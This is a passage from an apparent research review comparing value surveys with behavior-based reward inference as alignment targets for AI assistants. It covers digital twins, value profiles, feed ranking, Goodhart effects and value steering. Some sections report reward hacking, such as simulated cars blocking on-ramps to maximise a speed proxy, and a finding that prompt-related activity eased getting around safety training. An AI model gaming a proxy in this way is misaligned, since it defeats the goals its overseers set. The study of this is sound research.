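| Questionnaires | 69.3% | .29 |
| Interview and questionnaires | 72.8% | .29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks apart | 79.5% | .21 |

Self-reports predicted opinions well. Together, the two-hour interview and the long set of questionnaires closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographic facts and the consistency of people's own answers. For choices in games with money at stake, they added nothing, and no simulation did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own earlier choices in these games were considerably closer to their later ones (last row), so there were individual differences to predict, and past behavior predicted them better than self-reports did.

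That row also shows past behavior under its most favorable conditions, because people played exactly the same game again only two weeks later. Park and colleagues did not test whether someone's choices in one game predict their choices in a different one, which would be closer to what an assistant has to do. Surveys had a similar advantage in predicting opinions, which the researchers describe as "like predicting like."

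The language model may also have caused the failure in the games, because it tended to make its simulated people choose whatever earned them the most. When a smaller model was trained on other participants' responses, its error fell to .24 with interviews and questionnaires, but it reached .25 with demographic facts alone, and it gave nearly everyone the same answer. This model made its simulated people too generous, so the test does not show how much a model without either bias could learn from the self-reports. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values sincerely without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

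Self-reports predict opinions less well, too, when the new questions are less like the ones people have already answered. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people, or digital twins, from their answers to about 500 questions, which took nearly two and a half hours to complete. More than half of the questions concerned personality, and others covered reasoning, economic preferences and willingness to pay for products. The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article.

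The twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at .20 on average. The correlation was .145 for twins built from 14 demographic facts and .08 for a model given no information about the person. The full twins would therefore place someone on the right side of the median about 56 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the demographic twins, at just under 55 percent.

Peng and colleagues also report an accuracy of 75 percent, measured by how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the scale. A twin that picks 6 when the person picked 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83 percent. Random answers score 63 percent, and the full twins did not significantly outperform the demographic ones.

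Part of the contrast between the two projects comes from how they calculate correlations. As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's team correlated answers across questions within each person, while Peng's team correlated answers across people for each question. With the first method, a model can score well by predicting what most people have in common. In Park's study, simulations based on demographic facts correlated at .73 with people's personality scores, but their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample average for everyone. The correlation across people is the relevant one for personalization, because a developer doesn't need a survey to learn what most users share.

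The twin study is the better test of prediction in new situations, but it cannot show whether surveys or behavior predict better. The twins received questionnaire answers and experimental choices together, and in the main comparison the researchers did not separate the contributions of the two. In addition, most of the outcomes were stated attitudes and intentions rather than behavior. The result is still evidence against the idea that a long enough questionnaire will let a model infer what someone thinks about almost anything.

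### Value profiles inferred from ratings

A profile of someone's values can be inferred from their past judgments instead of a questionnaire. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's judgments, for instance about which comments were toxic, and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model, trained on other people's judgments, used the description to predict the person's other judgments. The researchers compared this with giving the second model the past judgments themselves, demographic facts, or no information about the person.

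They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions. For example, if the average prediction error is 1.00 without any information about the person, 0.80 with past judgments and 0.85 with a profile, the judgments reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75 percent of the useful information. On the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, the best profiles kept more than 70 percent.

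Past judgments generally predicted best, followed by profiles and then demographic facts. For political opinions, however, party affiliation and other demographic facts predicted better than profiles did. Profiles and demographic facts together usually predicted better than either alone.

This result favors observed judgments over stated values only in a limited sense. The profiles were summaries of the judgments, so they could hardly have predicted better than the judgments themselves. Sorensen and colleagues mention that profiles could come from a survey instead, but they did not run one. They also predicted only judgments of the same kind as those they had used, so the experiment did not test new settings, where a description of someone's values might predict better than a list of their judgments of comments.

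The finding still matters for the choice between targets, because a developer can express much of the information in someone's ratings as a description of their values. This loses a moderate amount of accuracy, but the user can read and correct the description, which is difficult with the numbers inside a reward model. For toxicity and political opinions, the developer might not need a separate profile for each person. Eight shared profiles, one per group of people, predicted judgments about as well as individual profiles did.

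### Feeds ranked by values or by engagement

Social media companies infer what users want from their behavior on a very large scale, ranking posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or linger. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried ranking posts by Schwartz's values instead. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the nineteen values. The system multiplied each score by the user's weight for that value, added up the results and put the posts with the highest totals first.

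In the first experiment, 141 Twitter users completed the PVQ. The researchers then reordered posts from each person's feed by one of that person's leading values. Participants saw the reordered feed beside the ordinary one, without labels, and had to pick the one with more content reflecting that value. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100 percent for dominance, which was tested on only four people, to 47 percent for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

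These figures show that a model can recognize values in posts and that users can see the result. They provide little evidence about the survey, because the researchers told participants which value to look for. Participants might have recognized a feed built on someone else's leading value just as easily.

The second experiment is a better test of whether survey scores predict what people want. Participants set their own weights with sliders, and 47 of them could adjust all nineteen. Each person's slider settings correlated with their PVQ scores at .39 on average. That correlation is clear but weak for two self-reports about the same values from one session, and some of it probably reflects priorities that nearly everyone shares. One possible reason it isn't higher is that someone may care deeply about their country's security without wanting to read about threats to it every morning.

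The value-based feeds and the ordinary feeds ranked posts in almost unrelated orders, with an average rank correlation of .06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation shows only that the two rankings differ. All the posts had already passed through Twitter's engagement filter, and the researchers did not measure whether people were more satisfied with the new feed or would have kept using it.

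In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

In one study, Twitter users rated the posts chosen by the platform's algorithm slightly higher overall than the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's posts also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their posts than when they saw the most recent ones. Engagement data therefore predicted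 further engagement well but was a poor predictor of which political posts people would say they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also assembled a feed from the posts that each user had rated highest. This feed satisfied stated preferences better, but that result does not test prediction because the feed was built from the same ratings. It also contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped attacks on the user's own political side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

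A user could sincerely score high on tolerance in a values survey and also say, when asked about a particular post, that they want more posts attacking their opponents. A feed based on the survey would hide those posts, and one based on ratings of single posts would show them. The ratings would probably better predict what the user asks to see next, which complicates the case for value surveys.

### A direct test of value scores and inferred reward

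None of these studies compares Schwartz scores with a reward inferred from the same people's choices. The self-control studies use tasks in place of behavior, the simulations use opinions and personality in place of values, and the feed experiments don't use survey scores and engagement to predict the same outcome. The evidence that value profiles do better than reward inference is therefore indirect.

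Researchers could test the two methods directly without much difficulty. They could have 1,000 users complete the PVQ-RR and also choose the better of two pieces of advice in 57 cases about work, so that both methods start from the same number of responses. They would fit a reward model to the choices. For the survey, they would need to set a rule for turning value scores into predictions before seeing any outcomes, such as one based on labels for how well each option serves each value. A month later, the same users would make real decisions about work and about money or family. The researchers could compare both methods' predictions with predictions based on demographics, and have users repeat some decisions to see how consistent they are.

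The choices would probably predict the later decisions about work better than the survey would, because the setting stays the same and ambiguity about the reward would do little harm. The decisions about money and family would be the real test of the advocates' claim. If the reward model predicted those better too, the survey would be useful mainly for users with no record of choices. If the survey predicted them better, the researchers should add its scores to the reward model, since a developer who has both kinds of data has no reason to use only one.

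## Whether an alignment target has to predict behavior

Comparing surveys with observed behavior as predictors settles which to use only if an alignment target ought to predict what people do, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for example, do not aim for that. A critic of value surveys could answer with this argument:

1. An assistant's target should represent what its user values.
2. People tend to act on what they value.
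3. A good measure of someone's values should therefore predict their behavior.
4. Survey scores predict behavior weakly.
5. Survey scores are therefore a poor measure of values and should not serve as a target.

The fourth premise holds up well for single acts. The step from the second premise to the third is much weaker. People could tend to act on their values and still be influenced more by money, habit and other people's expectations in most of their choices. In that case, even a perfect measure of values would predict behavior badly.

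### A smoker who values health

Suppose Carla, one of the invented respondents from earlier, says that health is among the most important things in her life but smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She may value her health and be addicted, in which case her behavior doesn't reflect what she values. She may care about health but care more about the calm and company that smoking gives her, in which case her answer ranks health too high. Or she may be giving the answer that people expect.

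Both explanations fit the number of cigarettes Carla smokes, but her other behavior helps us choose between them. If she has tried to quit twice, pays for nicotine patches and never smokes near her children, her concern for health clearly affects what she does. If she has never tried to quit and mentions health only when asked, her stated concern may just be a polite answer.

A target can predict a person's behavior well even if she doesn't endorse it. She endorses a target if, after thinking it over, she wants it to guide the help she gets. Suppose Carla smokes but is concerned about her health. A target fitted to her purchases would predict her behavior well, but an assistant that followed it would remind her to buy cigarettes before she ran out. If the target included her concern for health, it would predict her smoking badly, but the assistant might help her stop. People who defend endorsed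 values as targets think these values matter most where behavior falls short of them, since a target that matched Carla's behavior perfectly would never give the assistant a reason to suggest anything else.

An obvious objection is that this defense could be made for any professed value. Saying that health matters takes no effort, nearly everyone says it, and a value that never affects what a person does may be mere self-presentation. That seems right, but it supports a weaker requirement than the critic's third premise. A real value should make some difference somewhere, for example to what people attempt, what they regret or what help they accept. A health score would be most useful to an assistant if it predicted whether Carla would welcome help quitting, and her cigarette count is a poor guide to that.

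### Which wants have authority

Philosophers objected to using people's choices as the standard well before anyone proposed using survey scores. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) compares six things an AI system could align with: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behavior reveals, the preferences a person would have if informed and rational, interests, and values. He finds three faults in revealed preferences. First, people want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. Second, they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Third, people with few opportunities learn to want less than they deserve.

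The general point behind these faults is that facts about what people do cannot settle what anyone ought to do. Gabriel applies this equally to what people already believe, so his argument does not favor surveys over observed choices. He accepts that AI systems will in practice align with beliefs about value, and he thinks the main task is to find fair principles for people whose beliefs differ. Surveys could help by showing what people believe. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

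Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why choices can be informative without being authoritative. In their model, people evaluate their options by several values, weigh those evaluations against one another as far as they can, and then decide. The resulting preference is therefore evidence about those values. They would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. If Carla books a course to quit smoking after weeks of hesitation, that would count for more than the cigarette she lights after an argument.

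But they do not make Carla's values the whole target either. In their view, an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include recognizing that a person's values can outrank an immediate request, not manipulating those values, and leaving hard choices to the person. Accurate prediction still matters, because an assistant that does not expect Carla to crave a cigarette after dinner will help her less, but it does not set the standard for treating her well. They do accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Ahmed and colleagues take up their critique and add that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

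Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are the wrong target, but reject their proposal that everyone affected negotiate the standards. A fair negotiation among people who tolerate bribery, they object, may endorse bribery. They would train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let them adapt to local values only inside those limits, for instance on how far to rely on family in old age. They call this aligning AI with people's aspirations. Their main example is that users say they want honesty but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

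The honesty limit matters in Carla's case because a system rewarded for getting her to quit could learn to exaggerate the danger. Kazeev and Phan rule out such deception, even when it is well meant. Some of their evidence counts against using either surveys or choices as targets. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. These are stated views, so people can sincerely endorse what Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to reject. Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that their own limits are culturally biased by pointing to external benchmarks, such as whether a forecast comes true. Such benchmarks make the limits easier to check, but choosing them still requires a judgment about values.

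What people endorse also depends on when they are asked. Carla wants a cigarette now, wants to have quit by summer and values health in general. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences have several such layers and that it is unclear which should be authoritative. It adds that interaction with an AI system partly creates the preferences the system is supposed to satisfy. This makes prediction a weaker test, because an assistant can make its own forecasts come true. If it predicts that Carla will keep smoking and stops mentioning ways to quit, its forecasts may become more accurate while she becomes worse off.

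### Values drawn from concrete cases

Klingefjord and colleagues try to find the values people endorse without asking them to describe themselves in the abstract. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one that allows an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy reflects a value.

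A chatbot interviews people about a case, such as a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and asks what they pay attention to in similar choices. It turns the answers into a short list called a values card. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another and judge whether that person became wiser. Their judgments link the cards into a network called the "moral graph", which serves as the alignment target.

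This addresses the worry about self-presentation. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such values to be harder to fake, because people learn what a value requires them to notice by acting on it. Carla can describe how she watches for the craving after dinner if she has really tried to quit, but probably not if she is repeating a slogan. Still, the link to behavior is looser than this suggests, because when participants cannot recall living by a value, the chatbot may ask about someone they admire, and the card can then record admiration alone.

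In a trial with 500 Americans, 97 percent ended up with a card and 89 percent felt well represented. These figures show that people recognized themselves in the result, but they could also recognize themselves in a flattering description that was inaccurate. Participants accepted values that others had expressed about a different case as often as values from their own case, about 38 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize, though it could also mean that some cards are broad enough to fit almost anything. They also acknowledge that the language model that wrote the stories may have biased the judgments.

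*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Gabriel, Zhi-Xuan, Klingefjord, Lowe, Edelman and others, develops this approach. It proposes that systems accept something as a value only if it meets certain conditions, such as that people arrived at it by grappling with moral situations or accept it as a justification for acting. The paper acknowledges that such methods are still mostly theoretical. Still, it offers a sensible middle position, in which a connection to practice helps show that a value is genuine, but behavior is not the standard.

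### Picking the best option by an imperfect measure

Even if people endorse a target, a system still has to measure how well each option serves it, and the measure usually overrates the highest-scoring option. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will usually get players whose ability is less exceptional than their height.

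Suppose an assistant drafts 100 answers and picks the one that scores highest. If scores and real merit are both normally distributed and correlate at *r*, then on average:

gain in real merit = *r* × highest score

Both sides are measured in standard deviations from the mean. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected highest of *n* scores as (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is 2.50 for 100 options.

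| Correlation between score and real merit | Average gain from picking the best of 100 | Chance that the pick is worse than an average option |
|---|---|---|
| .2 | 0.5 | 31% |
| .5 | 1.25 | 8% |
| .8 | 2.0 | under 1% |

Under these assumptions, a correlation of .2 is therefore useful. The picks are on average half a standard deviation better than the mean, although their scores are five times as far above it and nearly a third of the picks are worse than average.

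The gain can fall short of the formula's prediction when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose scores correlate with merit at .8, except that one answer in a hundred contains wording that makes the scoring model wrongly add ten standard deviations to the answer's score. The overall correlation drops to .57, for which the formula predicts a gain of 1.4. The actual gain is only about 0.9, because 63 percent of the time at least one of the 100 answers contains such wording, and the assistant picks one that does.

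El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the real aim plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and aim among the top-scoring options shrinks very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the error has heavier tails than the aim, so that extreme values are more common in the error, the correlation at the top can become negative, and stricter selection then does harm. They suggest that in such cases keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1 ÷ *r*² − 1) can backfire, where *r* is the overall correlation between measure and aim. At a correlation of .99 that fraction is 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of .99995. Below about .71 the formula gives more than 100 percent, so no amount of selection is safe by this rule.

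*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, with heavy-tailed errors, extreme selection ends up choosing options that are on average no better than random ones, which loses all the gains but does no further damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome can be far below average if the size of the errors depends on how well an option serves the real aim, for instance if the worst answers are the most likely to be overrated by the measure.

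Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that the Goodhart effect stays mild when both the aim and the error have light tails, meaning extreme values are rare, even if the two are related. Optimization also remains useful when the aim has a heavier tail than the error, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). A developer would have to find out which case applies to advice scored by a user's values.

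### Differences among people and among options

The correlation of .20 between self-enhancement and lying, from the experiment described earlier, describes how people differ from one another. This calculation instead requires data on how the options open to one person differ, and on whether the better-scoring options are better for that person. Using the .20 here would therefore be a mistake, although it would appear to give a gain of half a standard deviation.

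A survey measure of values might be a useful alignment target even if it doesn't predict how people's behavior differs. If everyone valued health equally, health scores could not predict who smokes, but an assistant that ranked options by their effect on health might still serve everyone well.

The reverse can also happen. In this invented example, an assistant scores three savings plans for each of three users. Each score depends on how cautious the plan is and how much the user values security. The number after each score is how satisfied the user would be with the plan a year later.

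| | Bold plan | Middle plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | score 7, satisfaction 9 | score 8, satisfaction 8 | score 9, satisfaction 7 |
| Ben | score 4, satisfaction 6 | score 5, satisfaction 5 | score 6, satisfaction 4 |
| Carla | score 1, satisfaction 3 | score 2, satisfaction 2 | score 3, satisfaction 1 |

Across all nine plans, score and satisfaction correlate at .80. Users who value security are more satisfied whatever they choose, perhaps because they already had savings. But within each user's plans the correlation is −1, so an assistant that picks the highest-scoring plan gives all three users the plan they will like least.

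In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define the kind of correlation that optimization requires, and measure it over the situations one system encounters and the actions it takes before optimization. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely. The true score, based on total commuting time, became about 25 times worse.

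The same breakdown occurred in all five of their test environments, including one that trained a language model on a learned reward. So even a correlation over the right set of actions may not hold under optimization. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) had found that systems can exploit a faulty reward while it still correlates clearly with the true one. It also found that the correlation depends on which version of the system researchers use to measure it.

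### What would set a threshold

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly things can go, whatever the distribution of errors:

gain in the real aim ≥ (gain on the measure − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) ÷ *r*

Both gains are in standard deviations, and *D* (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the system's behavior has moved from its starting point. When an assistant picks the highest-scoring of *n* random drafts, *D* is *n*² ÷ (2*n* − 1) − 1. If the scores are normally distributed, one can then calculate the correlation that guarantees a result at least as good, on average, as a random draft.

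| Number of drafts | Correlation needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 2 | .21 |
| 4 | .42 |
| 10 | .67 |
| 100 | .93 |

These are worst-case figures, and with normal errors any positive correlation would help. They are still less strict than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule, which concerns when further selection makes the result worse, even if it remains better than a random pick. No single correlation can therefore qualify or disqualify a target. A weak measure may be good enough for choosing between two reasonable drafts but dangerous as the sole training objective. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing departures from the original behavior, more heavily when the correlation is weaker. With the best settings, this penalty outperformed the original behavior in all five environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

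To set a threshold for value profiles, researchers would need to know how well a profile's scores correlate with the same user's judgments across different options. They could take real requests, generate 100 answers to each, score them with the user's profile and ask that user to judge a random sample. The user would also have to judge the top-scoring answers, because a random sample contains few of the extreme cases where the measure is most likely to fail. Researchers could then compare the profile's top choice with the answer the assistant normally gives and the one it would pick using a stranger's profile. If the stranger's profile did equally well, surveying the user would have added nothing.

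The threshold would be the lowest correlation at which the selected answers reliably beat the usual ones, and it should be higher for medical or financial advice, where a bad answer does more harm. Researchers would also have to choose when to ask for the judgments. If Carla is advised to quit, she may resent the advice that evening and be grateful for it a month later, so the correlation will depend on which rating they count.

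## What AI systems trained or tested on value constructs do

After choosing a target, developers still have to get a model to act on it. A language model could learn to answer a values questionnaire as they want without changing the advice it gives. Researchers have therefore looked for effects beyond the questionnaire, in models' moral judgments, their choices between options, and their actions when carrying out tasks with software tools.

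### Turning answers into value scores

To train a model toward a chosen profile of Schwartz's ten values, developers need to know which values an answer expresses. Yao and colleagues collected 5,000 answers from language models to 2,500 questions, most of them meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4 labeled each answer on 58 narrower value items five times, using different prompts, and the researchers kept the majority label. When the five rounds disagreed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology decided. The researchers then used the item labels to score each answer −1, 0 or +1 on each of the ten values.

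One of the questions was how much hitmen cost. An answer that called hiring one illegal and addressed anyone in danger scored +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. Another answer listed typical prices, which scored +1 on achievement and −1 on conformity and security. Suppose a developer's target is +1 on all four of these values and 0 on the other six. The distances from the target are:

warning: √(1²) = 1

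price list: √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3

The warning misses the target only on achievement, so training that rewards short distances would favor it.

Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on these labels to score new answers automatically. The best one matched the labels 83 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 94 percent for stimulation, but that value rarely comes up in answers about crime and abuse, so a model that always answered 0 would probably do well too. Its accuracy was only 63 percent for benevolence, which helps separate safe answers from unsafe ones. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to exploit such errors. The 2023 paper outlines several ways to train a chatbot this way, but its results mainly concern the scoring.

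### Training on survey ratings

Nie and colleagues trained models on the survey itself. They wrote 594 short statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, including one for achievement about aiming high and working to get there. They combined these with differently worded instructions to make about 16,000 survey questions, each asking for a rating from 1 to 6. Three open models answered the questions: Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. All three are far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

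For each value, the researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on that model's own ratings, with only the ratings for that value changed to 1. They also trained a control copy on the unchanged ratings. On statements not used in training, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

To see whether anything changed outside the survey, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labeled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts that people who care more or less about that value would give. In one post, someone refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend because they have only just got out of debt themselves. The value at stake is security, so people who care a lot about it would side with the poster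 and people who care little would blame them. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found them generally reasonable, with average scores above 4 out of 5.

A copy trained to rate security low should lean more toward blaming the poster than the control copy does. Nie and colleagues measured this as:

shift = rise in the low-value verdict − rise in the high-value verdict + ½ × rise in the third verdict

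The table shows the average shift in percentage points for the seven values with enough posts.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
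| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The formula makes these shifts look larger than they are because it counts movement on both sides. If 9 points of probability move from one verdict directly to the opposite one, the formula gives a shift of 18. Qwen's average therefore corresponds to about 9 points of probability and Falcon's to about 2.5. Security alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's average, which would be 9.5 on the formula's scale without it.

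Still, training only on survey ratings changed how all three models judged situations that look nothing like a survey. This is the best evidence so far that training on a construct-level target can affect a model's judgments outside the questionnaire. However, Nie and colleagues measured only the probabilities of three fixed verdicts and did not test whether the models' advice in open conversation changed.

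### The failure with conformity

Training lowered the models' ratings of conformity by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but their verdicts shifted slightly in the opposite direction to the one intended. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the conformity statements was the cause. About three quarters of the statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth contained words for active pursuits, such as "choose" or "improve". They had GPT-4o rewrite the statements to describe things a person does, while keeping the value the same. After training on the new versions, all three models' verdicts shifted in the intended direction, by 3.6, 2.8 and 2.0 points.

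Rewriting statements the other way, so that self-direction, benevolence and universalism merely "matter" to the speaker, weakened the effects more, and the effects of all three values shrank in every model. For universalism in Qwen, the shift fell from 14.6 points to −11.8, so lowering the rating made the model's judgments favor universalism more.

The failure also depends partly on the scoring. If the third verdict gets no credit, conformity shows a small positive shift of 1.7 points in Falcon, but still none in the other two models. The effect of wording is a more serious problem for developers. The portraits of conformity in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) also describe obeying rules and not upsetting others. Training on such items could teach a model to report less conformity without changing its judgments.

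Developers will often want to strengthen a value instead, but this worked less well. When Nie and colleagues set the target ratings to 6, the average shifts in the intended direction were 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 points. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise the ratings.

The researchers also had the models play text adventure games that award points for reaching goals and record harmful acts. Lowering achievement reduced the game score in all three models, and harmful acts also became somewhat less frequent. Lowering power had no consistent effect. The power statements were mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, while the games record power-seeking and harm to others. A survey value and a behavior can therefore share a label without being closely related, as the research on people's value instantiations also suggests.

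### The comparison with preference optimization

Nie and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts. Direct preference optimization produced average shifts of 1.1 points in Falcon, −3.6 in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen, far below the shifts from survey ratings. Adjusting the models' internal activity without training also had little effect.

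The comparison involved no one's actual preferences, so it does not show that value surveys work better than learning from preferences. The researchers took each survey statement, had a language model write an opposing one, and chose which of the two the model being trained should prefer. To make it value achievement less, for instance, they marked the statement against ambition as the better text. Both methods therefore started from the same survey statements and the same decision about which value to lower.

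Reward inference would start from people's choices between answers to real requests. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on users' survey ratings and another on the same users' choices, then ask the users which copy serves them better. The experiment by Nie and colleagues shows only that, for this material, ratings worked better as a training format than pairs.

Even that result may not carry over to other data. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to suppress the value of power, using examples of actions in everyday scenarios. Preference optimization changed the model's score for power by up to 0.125 in the intended direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.029. These figures contradict the paper's text, which describes fine-tuning as more effective.

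### Steering with prompts

Most systems for individual users, including Poole and Jahanbakhsh's simpler versions, describe the values in a prompt because training a separate model for every user is expensive. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) asked a 13-billion-parameter model to continue 1,000 everyday conversations in line with a named value. A classifier judged whether each reply expressed that value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.57 with a neutral prompt to 0.83. Self-direction gained the most (0.39 to 0.85) and conformity the least (0.44 to 0.54). The classifier is rough, with an overall F1 score of 0.66 on labeled test data, where 1 is perfect.

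In *ValueFlow*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can control how strongly a model expresses a value. They asked ten models to answer 500 questions as someone who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values one of 32 values, rights and duties. Another model then scored each answer by ranking it against texts of known strength. They used ranking because direct ratings were unreliable. When several models rated the same texts, they disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed a value 48 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent under ranking.

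The models differed greatly in how far they shifted. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted strongly in both directions and even expressed rejection of benevolence and universalism. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly shifted when prompted to reject such values. That resistance is useful if a user asks for a cruel assistant, but it also means the same profile will produce different advice on different models.

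Some values were also harder to steer than others. Models expressed more hedonism when asked, but it was harder to get them to express less. Security was already high by default, and steering mostly lowered it. Conformity barely changed in either direction, and it has now had the worst or nearly the worst results in three studies with different methods. One possible reason is that short answers to everyday questions rarely involve following or breaking rules.

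Prompting for several values at once, as a profile requires, caused the most trouble. Prompts could raise two compatible values together, roughly as intended, but when the values opposed each other, models tended to favor one. When a prompt set five values, one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative, the strongly positive value largely determined the result. Models usually weakened the negative values rather than rejecting them. If an assistant received Ana's scores of +1.5 for benevolence, +0.5 for security and −1.5 for power, it would probably stress benevolence, and her low regard for power might have little effect. This makes Poole and Jahanbakhsh's decision to supply only two leading values and a list of low ones look sensible.

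Kim and colleagues also used value profiles to predict opinions. They built profiles for 22 groups of Americans, such as members of a party or religion, from 5 percent of the groups' survey answers. Three models then predicted each group's most common answer to other questions. Average accuracy was 51 to 57 percent when the models were given only the group's identity and 56 to 59 percent with a profile. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5 to 57.4 percent on religious groups but fell slightly on regional ones. The profiles came from answers to opinion questions, so the study mostly measures how well a group's opinions predict its other opinions, not how well an individual's do.

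Prompting and training may also work differently inside a model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity when it expressed a value unprompted and when a prompt told it to. The two patterns partly overlapped, and strengthening either one made the model express the value more. The part found only under prompting also made the model follow instructions more closely in general, even instructions meant to get around its safety training. The part found only without a prompt was associated with more varied wording. Developers therefore can't assume that a value profile that works well in a prompt will have the same effects when the model is trained on it.

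### Effects on other values

Among people, a rise in one value tends to come with small rises in similar values and falls in opposing ones. If models behave similarly, a developer who strengthens the value of security in a model may also strengthen conformity and weaken self-direction. Chen and Shen call such unintended changes a tax on alignment.

Researchers generated scenarios for 12 countries and 11 topics, with actions that express or suppress particular values. Four models rated the actions before and after steering, mostly with prompts containing two, four or eight examples. The researchers calculated how much each value's score changed in every scenario, then correlated the changes between values. If conformity rises in the same scenarios as security, the two values are coupled.

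Steering models toward a target shifted some values and barely changed others, depending on the target. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the most strongly coupled. These values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle, which Chen and Shen take as a sign that models organize values somewhat as people do. But the models may just have learned from text which values people mention together.

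However, the coupling seems to have been weak. The overall measure ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 under prompting. The published formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so the researchers presumably left those out. If so, the typical correlation between changes in two different values was only about 0.03 to 0.05. Chen and Shen also emphasize that the amount of coupling can differ even when gains on the target are similar, but many of these differences are no larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

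This means a single prompt is unlikely to cause large side effects on average, though averages can hide big changes in particular scenarios. Strongly coupled values also showed more shifts toward extreme ratings. When Nie and colleagues trained models to raise one value, the ratings of other values also moved only slightly, but the training was designed to keep those ratings fixed. A developer who raises one value without doing this may see larger changes.

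### Whether models choose what they say they value

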